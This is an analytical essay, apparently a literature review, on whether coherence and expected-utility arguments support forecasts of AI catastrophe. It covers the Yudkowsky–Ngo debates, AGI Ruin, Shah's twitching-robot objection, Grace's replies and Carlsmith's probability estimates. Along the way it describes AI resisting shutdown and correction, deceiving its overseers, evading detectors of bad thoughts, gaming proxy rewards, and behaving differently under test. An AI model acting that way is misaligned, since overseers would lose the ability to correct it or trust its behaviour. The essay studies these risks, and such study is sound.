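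The difficulty doesn't follow from coherence alone, because a perfectly coherent agent that gives enough weight to its operators' wishes will let them switch it off. Soares noted that the theorems leave open what goal an agent has. The argument therefore also needs the claim that training will produce general competence much more readily than it will produce this deference to operators. Both men accepted that such an agent was possible in principle, and said that someone with enough mastery could even build a mind that believed 2 + 2 = 5. They doubted that anyone would acquire that mastery in time.

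### Ngo's doubts

Ngo agreed that much of this described AI in the limit of advanced capabilities. He doubted that it described earlier systems, ones only just capable enough to do research that humans can't. If those systems could help solve the alignment problem, people might never have to tackle the hardest version of it without AI help.

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was assuming that traits that occur together in humans must also occur together in AI. Humans evolved in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded seeking power. A neural network trained to prove theorems has no such history, so it might understand the world better than people do but be much less inclined to act on it. Ngo cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He also imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent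 at those but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because its training had not rewarded a long memory.

Another of Ngo's examples was a system that produces plans for hypothetical situations. It has to reason about how to achieve a result, but it isn't trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But he pointed out that if its users gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change.

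Ngo asked whether training could at least produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Yudkowsky conceded more about mathematics. He thought a superhuman theorem prover without agency might well be feasible, and said nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out. But he could see no way to save the world with theorems. He believed the first developers of AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He also believed that any such act would require the dangerous kind of planning.

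Soares suspected that this was close to the main point of disagreement. Ngo might accept that powerful plans are like lasers and still expect humanity to manage without them. If so, two people could agree about coherence but give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because they disagree about how much AI has to do before the danger passes.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed in mid-September, Ngo compared consequentialism to an earlier idea of Yudkowsky's. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasised AI that improves itself. AI then became much more capable without improving itself. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction and was now doing the same with consequentialism. Even if the claims about goal-directed AI were true, he said, they would lead to extinction only if nothing else made them less relevant first. Yudkowsky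 replied that his argument about self-improvement had concerned what happens once AI is capable enough, and that it still held, though something else had happened sooner.

Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes more likely than others, and act on both. For example, someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He also predicted that an AI trained until it solves many new problems will, roughly and by default, weigh outcomes by value and likelihood and divide its resources accordingly. Ngo was unsatisfied because he thought that fitting a theory to facts everyone already knows is easy to do and easy to overrate.

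He had a point, and Yudkowsky's examples have another weakness. People who give Allais's answers also want some things more than others and act on what they expect, yet no utility function fits their choices. Everyday observations like Yudkowsky's therefore support the claim that capable agents are goal-directed much more than the claim that they maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he lacked the kind of evidence physicists have for thermodynamics, and said he had adjusted his confidence for that.

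Later that month, Ngo began his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected it to need. By the end of the September debates he had not changed his mind much, though he expected to change it somewhat after thinking longer about Yudkowsky's views.

### The reasons given in *AGI Ruin*

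In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Most of them don't use coherence.

His main reason is that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but the first failure of a sufficiently dangerous one kills them. He attributes "practically all of the real lethality" to this, and says that with unlimited retries people would work out what to do within a hundred years. There is also a deadline, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Building only weak, safe systems would not stop the other developers.

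Several more reasons concern training. Developers can't let an AI try to kill them and then penalize it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edited version of the list, gives reasons to doubt that it will. Evolution selected human ancestors strictly for reproductive success, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, training an AI on a precise objective may not make it want that objective. Rewarding an AI when people approve of its behaviour doesn't solve this, because it could also get the reward by deceiving or replacing those people. Developers also can't check by looking inside the AI, because they don't understand what the numbers in a neural network represent. If they train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

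A very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival could cause a catastrophe even if it doesn't maximize expected utility.

Coherence appears in a group of entries about why competence should spread to new situations more easily than good behaviour does. Yudkowsky had discussed the same asymmetry with Rohin Shah in November 2021, in the last conversation in MIRI's series. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a bad goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky adds that an agent could coherently have many different utility functions, whereas there is something like a single right answer about the world. He also thinks that a fairly simple "core structure" explains why general intelligence works at all, and that alignment has no equivalent.

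In the next entries, Yudkowsky applies this to correction and describes two approaches to alignment. Developers could try to give an AI exactly the right values, so that it would be safe even if nobody could stop it, but he considers those values far too complicated to teach on a first try. Or they could build an AI that lacks the right values but accepts correction. He considers this less hopeless but still unworkable, and cites MIRI's failure to find a coherent description of such an agent. He compares building one to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems but would probably break on new ones.

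The two groups of reasons are partly connected. If an AI with bad goals would let people turn it off, its developers could discover their mistake and start again, so they wouldn't have to succeed on the first critical try. The reason Yudkowsky considers most important therefore depends on corrigibility being hard. But corrigibility could be hard even if the coherence arguments are wrong. If training can't reliably give an AI the goal its developers intended, it also can't reliably make the AI willing to be shut down, and an AI with almost any other goal has a reason to resist shutdown.

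### Yudkowsky's probabilities

Yudkowsky was reluctant to give numbers. When Ngo asked how likely it was that a "miracle" would save humanity, he said that he did not find probabilities especially helpful there, and that if he had one, "I suspect I would not publish it." By a miracle he meant a favourable surprise that his model did not predict. Ngo then asked whether the figure was above or below 10%, and Yudkowsky said that it was below. The debates and *AGI Ruin* contain these statements about the odds:

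| Date | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2021 | "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, unless a miracle occurs" | How far humanity's current course falls short |
| Mid-September 2021 | "Less" (than 10%) | The chance that a miracle saves humanity |
| Mid-September 2021 | Not "at over 50% survival probability" | A world in which only two actors could ever build AGI |
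| June 2022 | "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" | More than existing techniques are on course to achieve |

The order of magnitude in the first of these measures the shortfall in humanity's efforts, not a probability. Yudkowsky was correcting Ngo's summary of how inadequate alignment techniques were, and he insisted that his correction was conditional on people continuing roughly as they were.

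The answer about miracles comes closest to an overall estimate. If humanity survives only through a miracle, as he had suggested a few days earlier, then a chance of less than 10% implies a risk of more than 90%. He explained that much of the pessimism in his answer came from how unprepared people seemed to take advantage of a miracle, which is a judgement about institutions and research rather than utility functions.

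The 2022 statement is about what happens if someone builds a powerful AGI with the techniques then available. It doesn't account for the chance that nobody builds one or that better techniques arrive first. Soares gave his own figure, above 77%, when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

Yudkowsky gives no derivation for any of his statements. *AGI Ruin* gives dozens of reasons, but it does not attach a probability of catastrophe to any of them or provide a rule for combining them. Coherence is therefore *background support* for his estimates. He used it to defend the assumption that capable AI will resist correction, but he never published a calculation that includes it.

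How much time Yudkowsky spent on consequentialism is a poor guide to its importance. He objected when Ngo's summary presented it as his core concept, and said he hadn't talked about it much until people started arguing with him. By his account, he argued at length about whatever his listeners rejected. Still, Soares described it as something Yudkowsky regarded as an obvious background fact, and a conclusion can depend heavily on facts that its author considers too obvious to discuss.

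Nobody can calculate how far Yudkowsky's estimate would fall without the coherence argument. His two approaches to alignment show what is missing. Let *g* be the chance that developers give an AI good enough goals, and *c* the chance that, if they don't, it accepts correction. If those are the only ways to survive, then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*)

With invented values of 5% for each, the risk is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If withdrawing the coherence argument raised *c* to 10%, the risk would fall to about 86%, and if it raised *c* to 50%, to about 48%. Yudkowsky didn't publish a value for either probability or say how much of his pessimism about correction came from coherence.

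He told Ngo that eliminating five reasons for failure "doesn't help much" if two harder ones remain, which suggests that his estimate would barely change. But in *AGI Ruin* he wrote that if developers could make an AI anything less than roughly certain to kill everybody, they could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he was right, removing any reason that was keeping the risk near certainty could greatly reduce it.

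## 2018–2022: The objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and the replies

Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, often heard a short argument for AI catastrophe: a superintelligent AI will be rational, so it will satisfy the VNM axioms and maximize expected utility, and therefore it will seek power and kill everyone. In 2018 Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the last step doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function.

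He separated two reasons for expecting AI to have goals. One is that intelligence by itself implies goals, and the other is that people are likely to build AI that has them. He objected only to the first.

### The twitching robot

Suppose a robot's motors are connected to a random number generator, so that all it does is twitch. Shah's recipe for a utility function that it maximizes is:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

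Here h is everything that has happened so far. Say the robot runs for three seconds, and in each second it either twitches or stays still. The generator makes it twitch, stay still, and twitch again, and each of these actions earns 1, for a total of 3. Each of the seven other possible sequences contains at least one action that earns 0, so none scores more than 2. The robot has therefore maximized this function. The same method works for a robot that never moves or one that conquers the world.

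A co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that the recipe needs one repair. Suppose the robot's second twitch breaks it, so that it scores 3 and stops. If it had stayed still instead, it would have lost a point but might have run for another ten seconds and collected ten more. The function therefore has to give 0 for everything after the robot first departs from its actual behaviour. Shah agreed and said he had been assuming that the robot runs forever.

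Shah's robot twitches without wanting to. A superintelligent robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, since it would have a reason to gather resources and protect itself from damage. If Shah's robot breaks down tomorrow, its behaviour still maximizes a utility function, one that assigns the highest utility to breaking down tomorrow.

An agent that loses money to a money pump can also be maximizing a utility function of this kind. Grace (2021), who disputes the lesson people draw from Shah's argument, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted a trip to Paris. Likewise, an agent that pays three dollars to swap A for C, C for B and B for A may have wanted that series of trades.

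Shah still sees the VNM theorem as useful for describing choices compactly. With ten possible outcomes, it takes 45 entries to record which of each pair an agent would choose. If its choices are transitive, a ranked list of ten is enough. Once the agent can also choose between gambles, there are infinitely many pairs, but if it satisfies the axioms, ten numbers still describe all its choices. The theorem doesn't limit what those numbers are, and Shah thinks the danger from AI depends almost entirely on what they are. He adds that in a world without chance, most of the axioms would not apply, and the theorem would require little more than transitivity. Hardly anyone would try to derive a catastrophe from transitivity, yet an AI with bad goals should be just as dangerous in such a world.

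Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its motors. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people, and anyone who appeals to it is now relying on the other reason for expecting AI to have goals.

Shah makes a similar point about the claim that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. A function could give 1 to some histories of the universe and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly give 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The worst result of that error would be a stubbed toe. The claim is more plausible for simple goals that leave out something people care about. Shah would expect an AI with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

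The argument from coherence to catastrophe includes the claim that advanced AI will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer, and the robot meets that description. The argument fails at the next step, the inference that the AI will have goals about the wider world.

### Ngo's search for a definition

In 2019, Richard Ngo tried to rule out utility functions that seem contrived, like the robot's, by restricting what a utility function can be about. He could not find a restriction that worked.

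He first observed that the VNM theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single moment, among hypothetical gambles with known odds. Predictions about AI concern the actual choices it will make over time, when it has to estimate the odds itself, and nobody had said what coherence means in that setting.

An agent might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It has wasted $150 if its preferences are about states of the world, such as which city it is in, but if they are about whole histories, it may like going round in a circle. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both use a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so their arguments seem to require preferences about states.

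But that restriction rules out reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world in any one year doesn't determine whether she has succeeded. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely remembering that he had played the rest.

The restriction also excludes little. An agent can do anything without being inconsistent if it is indifferent between all states or has strange enough beliefs. Even the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the journey. Ngo saw that one could require the agent to have reasonable beliefs and not be indifferent too often, and could ignore details that people consider trivial, but the theorems don't supply any of these conditions. He recommended that people stop using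 formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly vague.

Wei Dai proposed a repair that groups histories together whenever no designer, training procedure or other optimizing process would select for one over another. Nobody cares which random pattern the robot twitches in, so all such patterns count as the same outcome and no utility function can favour one of them. This excludes the robot. Ngo answered that the repair relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that someone who has those facts gains little by arguing from coherence. His answer seems too quick, because facts about what designers want could show that an AI will have goals about outcomes without showing how consistently it will pursue them, and coherence arguments might still help to show the latter.

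### Attempts to exclude the robot

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but looks for a link between coherence and goal-directedness that he missed. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. For example, the best way to guess a chess program's next move is usually to ask what would help it win. One could predict the twitching robot with a program that models the whole universe and picks the action with the most utility, but a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" would be far shorter and just as accurate. By this test, the robot is not goal-directed. Fernandez expects that the best way to predict most systems more intelligent than us will be to treat them as maximizers, or something close, but leaves the argument for later.

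Shah replied that this definition can't support an argument for AI risk because it proves too much. Many of his relatives have no better way to predict their laptops than to imagine that the laptops are trying to do something, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. He also thought that Fernandez was basing the argument on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, as Shah had asked.

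Alex Turner, who studies power-seeking mathematically, had another reason to discount the example of the twitching robot. He had proved that if an agent's rewards are drawn at random and it gives enough weight to the distant future, it usually does best by steering towards situations that keep more possibilities open. Twitching is best only under unusual reward functions. This argument also requires the premise that an AI's reward function will be typical. Turner acknowledged that someone could deny this premise, since developers don't choose reward functions at random, but he doubted that the objection mattered much.

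Other replies came from defenders of Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The essay doesn't claim that logic gives an agent its goals. Any consistent ranking of an agent's options would protect it from the simple money pump, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another. It also doesn't show that Robert, the hospital administrator in the essay's example, must want to save lives.

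One reviewer of the essay thought that critics who discussed the VNM theorem were addressing the wrong theorem. The theorems Yudkowsky had in mind assume that an agent would rather keep resources such as money or energy than waste them. On that assumption, an agent that could have reached the same result for less money has failed to maximize, so not everything counts as a maximizer. The reviewer expected real predictions to follow from such theorems, even about a bacterium swimming in search of food.

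Shah replied that he had read the essay before writing his own, and that he was about 98% confident that no particular theorem would change his objection. He agreed that a theorem has content once someone specifies the resources and assumes that the agent values them only as a means to other things. But he said the short case for catastrophe assumes only that the AI is intelligent, which specifies none of this. The reviewer accepted this answer, and the two ended in near agreement.

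Against Yudkowsky's side, the reviewer also noted that an idealized financial market doesn't waste money, yet in general no single utility function describes it. An agent might therefore avoid waste without maximizing expected utility. In a 2023 exchange with Thornley, Shah returned to what the theorems establish.

Yudkowsky replied years later in a comment under Shah's essay. As in his debates with Ngo, he based his argument on how AIs are trained. He said that if training grades an AI on later outcomes, it will penalize going round in circles, even though one can always invent a preference for histories that contain circles. He thought Shah had lost track of the original argument.

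Another commenter replied that one first has to explain why an AI would care about outcomes at all, and can then argue that a highly competent AI that does care about them will be dangerous. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's remarks about training were a good way to explain the first step, but that his earlier writing had taken it for granted. To show why this step matters, the commenter imagined a school class playing a stock-market game. The students only want the prices to show funny numbers and don't care about finishing with lots of pretend money, so they pass up easy profits. Someone else objected that those students would soon run out of money, and players who traded consistently would then dominate the market.

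That is a fair point about markets, where losing money means losing influence. It doesn't apply to a single AI with no competitors, where the pressure has to come from training or from the AI itself. Yudkowsky's answer gives good reason to doubt that training would produce anything like the twitching robot. But it is a prediction about how developers will train AI, so it supports Shah's claim that the theorems aren't enough on their own.

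### Grace's argument that coherence exerts a force

Grace replied to Shah in March 2021. She agreed that any behaviour could be coherent, but pointed out that forecasts are about probabilities, and coherence could make some behaviours much more likely without ruling any out.

She also argued that looking coherent isn't the same as being coherent. She named the twitching creature Alex and supposed that it has real preferences that conflict with each other. An observer can always invent a utility function that justifies its twitches. But if Alex doesn't want to make those twitches, and can notice the conflict and correct it, it will change, and so will its behaviour.

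Grace illustrates how there can be such a difference on the inside with two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive off. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple that disagrees will probably settle the matter and leave.

Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and can't attend the morning classes. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and is weighing these inconsistently, it has a reason to change how it decides.

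Grace then considers what a creature would be like after correcting itself. Suppose it is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. She expects it to settle on valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones, not to develop an unrelated desire. It would want much the same things as before but pursue them with less waste, and so more forcefully. Very few corrections would lead to an agent that wants only a particular series of twitches. She offers these as plausible guesses, and concludes that the pressure towards coherence is probably also a pressure towards goal-directedness, and so at least weakly towards risk.

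Some inconsistencies would survive. A creature that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change, though its owner may. If the owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have wasted money. Grace also allows that the arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences, and says in a footnote that it is unclear whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards.

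### What Shah and Ngo said to Grace

Shah told Grace that she had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He said the coherence argument works fine if an agent cares about fairly simple things, but he denied that intelligence alone makes an agent care about anything. He thought that advanced AI probably would care about things, but that this depended on how people built it. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't care about anything, and he thought it questionable whether GPT-3 did.

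Grace suggested distinguishing between having goals weakly, meaning being drawn to some outcomes some of the time, and having them strongly, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but they don't explain why an intelligent system would have weak goals in the first place. Shah agreed, and shared her view that this pressure is probably absent in systems with no goals and of unknown strength in other systems.

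This settled their disagreement. Shah told Grace that her summary of the subject, which AI Impacts (2021) published in April, looked good to him. He also changed "imply" to "entail" in the title of his essay. Another commenter had suggested the change because people often use "imply" for something that only makes a conclusion more likely.

Ngo and Grace did not settle their disagreement. Ngo said he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximizer, and he didn't think anyone else did. He did not say that Grace's claim about weak goals was false. Grace had distinguished an agent's preferences from its behaviour, but when she had to say what counts as a preference, she described it as a tendency to produce certain behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies on reaching zero. One could prove theorems about health points,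 and they obviously have something to do with health, but a doctor can't measure how many a patient has.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it would be useful for triage, but he worried about people using it to design an artificial liver, because health points don't describe cells or tissues. He thought utility functions were likewise the wrong tool for working out what goes on inside an AI.

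If Ngo is right, anyone who assigns a probability to advanced AI being an expected-utility maximizer is assigning it to a claim with no agreed meaning. Shah's reply to another commenter on Grace's essay suggests a way to avoid this problem. He proposed asking whether an AI considers various plans, predicts their consequences, scores them by some simple but misguided measure, and carries out the highest-scoring one. If it does, plans that disempower people will tend to score well. Shah agreed that other kinds of systems could be more or less coherent, but he thought this had little to do with whether they would take over the world.

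### Coherence as one support of three

In her 2022 list of counterarguments, Grace divides the case for catastrophe into three claims: superhuman AI will be goal-directed, its goals will be bad, and AI with bad goals will take control of the future. She lists coherence as one of three reasons for the first claim, and she has doubts about each reason.

| Reason to expect goal-directed AI | Grace's doubt |
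|---|---|
| It is useful, because its owner can give it an objective and leave the planning to it | Owners also want predictable behaviour, and a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal would harm them too |
| Training may produce it without anyone intending to | She doesn't know what training most naturally produces, and guesses that the systems of 2022 were closer to bundles of reflexes |
| Coherence arguments give partly goal-directed systems a reason to become more so | A system that corrects its inconsistencies one at a time may not become more consistent |

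Her example for the last of these is a creature that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now considers bananas, oranges and pears equally good, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences remain circular. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than improvements, but doesn't know.

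The three reasons may favour different kinds of goal-directedness, so we can't assume that coherence provides a third of the support. Grace thinks buyers would often prefer something well short of maximization, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She tentatively thinks training and coherence are more likely to produce something close to a maximizer. The difference matters for her second claim, that the goals will be bad, because she thinks maximization is what makes so many goals deadly.

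Grace adds that nobody knows how strong these pressures are, or how goal-directed an AI has to be to cause a disaster. She imagines a world in which AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't develop nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because they only behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable.

### What the objection did to the probabilities

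In the exchanges over Shah's and Grace's essays, nobody lowered a stated probability of catastrophe. Shah told Grace that his objection alone should not much change anyone's estimate of how likely people were to build goal-directed AI. He said someone whose whole case was "VNM theorem, therefore 99%" should become less confident, but he doubted anyone had reasoned like that. He wanted to limit which arguments people could use, and he said he worried about goal-directed AI himself.

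However, he later became more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed, for reasons unrelated to the theorems. When he wrote the essay, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for results, would lead to AGI, but he came to think this more likely.

Ngo gave no probability. He complained that the formal language of utility made the arguments seem stronger than they were, so anyone who relied on that language has reason to be less confident. In the 2022 list, Grace warned that she might include a gap in the case even if she thought it could probably be filled.

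In a separate article, Yudkowsky had given a 75% chance that any AI powerful enough to threaten or save humanity would have been under strong and general pressure to perform well, which is close to a premise of the coherence argument. He expected such pressure to remove the inconsistencies that people could notice. Shah wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by "optimized", but said that on his own reading he would have put the chance above 95%. Yudkowsky's 75% leaves a 25% chance that the coherence argument would not apply to such an AI, yet by 2021 he gave humanity less than a 10% chance of a miracle. He did not accept Shah's objection and answered it by appealing to what training rewards.

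Shah recommended basing the argument for AI risk on goal-directedness and giving reasons to expect AI systems to be goal-directed. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report does this and assigns a probability to each step of the argument.

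## 2021: Carlsmith's report gives an estimate designed not to need utility maximization

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most fully worked-out public estimate of the risk. It divides the case for catastrophe into six premises, gives a probability for each, and multiplies the probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. He lists, among the ways his approach differs from others, that he is "aiming to avoid reliance on models of 'utility function maximization'". He also puts less emphasis than some writers on AI that improves itself and on a single system taking over the world.

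Carlsmith wanted to answer objections that critics had raised since the early work, including those in Shah's essay, which he cites. Shah summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), and his short version of the argument began with the claim that people will probably build highly capable, agentic systems that understand their place in the world and pursue problematic objectives.

### The premises and the product

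The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. For example, the system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

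Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS is short for power-seeking) if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives, and "fully PS-aligned" if it wouldn't do so on any input that the laws of physics allow.

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
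| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
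| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

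Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he added a note raising that estimate to above 10%.

Multiplying six probabilities can also introduce a bias. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, splitting an argument into more premises will lower the product. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original figure. He didn't consider this much of a check, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

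### What a planner need not be

Carlsmith bases his concept of agentic planning on what people do when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it, or work out the safest way to cut down a tree. The planner uses a model of the world to choose actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria. An AI counts as an agentic planner if its internal process is close enough to this that someone could predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way.

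Carlsmith doesn't assume that it helps to think of the planner as "maximizing expected utility". He also doesn't assume that the planner has an explicit formula for its objectives, or that those objectives are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. The planner may plan only in some situations, and it may consist of many parts that do no planning themselves.

The report's definitions still exclude some things. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, counts as an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the games it plays. Thermostats, forest fires and randomly twitching robots aren't agentic planners, because they don't use a model of the world to pursue the outcomes they cause. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't one either, unless it chooses its words to promote an objective of its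 own.

Carlsmith's definition excludes the twitching robot, Shah's example of something that trivially maximizes a utility function. People who give Allais's answers can still plan a trip to San Francisco, and an AI that planned as they do could satisfy the definition while violating the VNM axioms.

### Why people would build planners

The 65% for premise 1 is a forecast of technical progress. Carlsmith bases it on his own judgement, expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's research, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%.

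In premise 2, Carlsmith explains why advanced AI would have objectives at all. He gives three reasons, and the main one is that people will want planners because they are useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions for their results, and an AI that couldn't do this would be of limited use. If planners turned out to have no special advantage at such tasks, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort". Unlike Omohundro, he doesn't appeal to AI repairing its own inconsistencies.

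Another reason is that existing techniques may favour planners even for tasks that don't require planning. The cheapest way to automate thousands of different jobs might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

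Planning might also arise as a byproduct of making systems more sophisticated. A system trained only to predict text might start making plans internally, and its designers might not be able to tell. In a footnote, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that optimizing anything hard enough may produce consequentialism by default. This is about as close as the report comes to Yudkowsky's claim that training makes AI coherent. But Carlsmith uses it to explain why planning might appear, and he doesn't argue that training would remove every inconsistency from the plans.

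The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that planning is less necessary than it seems. Carlsmith thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, though he doesn't think this would necessarily avoid the problem. A company could replace its chief executive with one system that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into tasks. Together, these systems would be trying to increase the company's earnings, even though no single one of them is.

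### Why the planners would have the wrong objectives

Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. He is less sure that practical PS-alignment will be, because developers can limit a system's capabilities and the situations it encounters. This is the main reason he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40%.

One of Carlsmith's reasons for the premise is that developers have to use proxies, measures that usually but not always match what they want. Developers trained an AI to finish a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. Another system, which people rated on how well it grasped an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to hold the object. These mistakes are easy to fix in weak systems. Carlsmith worries that they become harder to anticipate as AI gets better at finding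 solutions no human would think of, an ability that is also much of what makes AI useful.

His other main reason applies even when the measure is perfect. Developers mostly search for systems that perform well, without directly controlling those systems' goals. Suppose they train an AI to reach the exits of mazes, and a green arrow marks every exit in training. The AI may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even in a maze where the exit is somewhere else. Carlsmith also describes a simulation in which creatures evolved to hide from predators among trees. They became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

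This problem would remain even if an AI understood exactly what its developers wanted, because it might not want the same thing. If it wanted bananas and people rewarded it with bananas, it might behave perfectly for as long as the rewards continued.

Testing may not reveal the difference. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. These organisms had no preferences to make consistent, so an AI could presumably also learn to behave differently during tests without being coherent in the VNM sense.

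Thorstad accepts that objectives can go wrong in these ways but doubts that they will go wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to put far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the amount it could get would outweigh that harm. Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to this, and that many of them involve very simple systems. Carlsmith's examples support the claim that developers lack precise control over objectives, but they are much weaker evidence about how large the errors will be in systems that understand people well.

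### Instrumental convergence as an empirical claim

Carlsmith still has to explain why an AI with the wrong objectives would seek power. His example is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but during certain storms it supplies only town A. This could do serious harm without threatening humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to help it calculate how to supply town A, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

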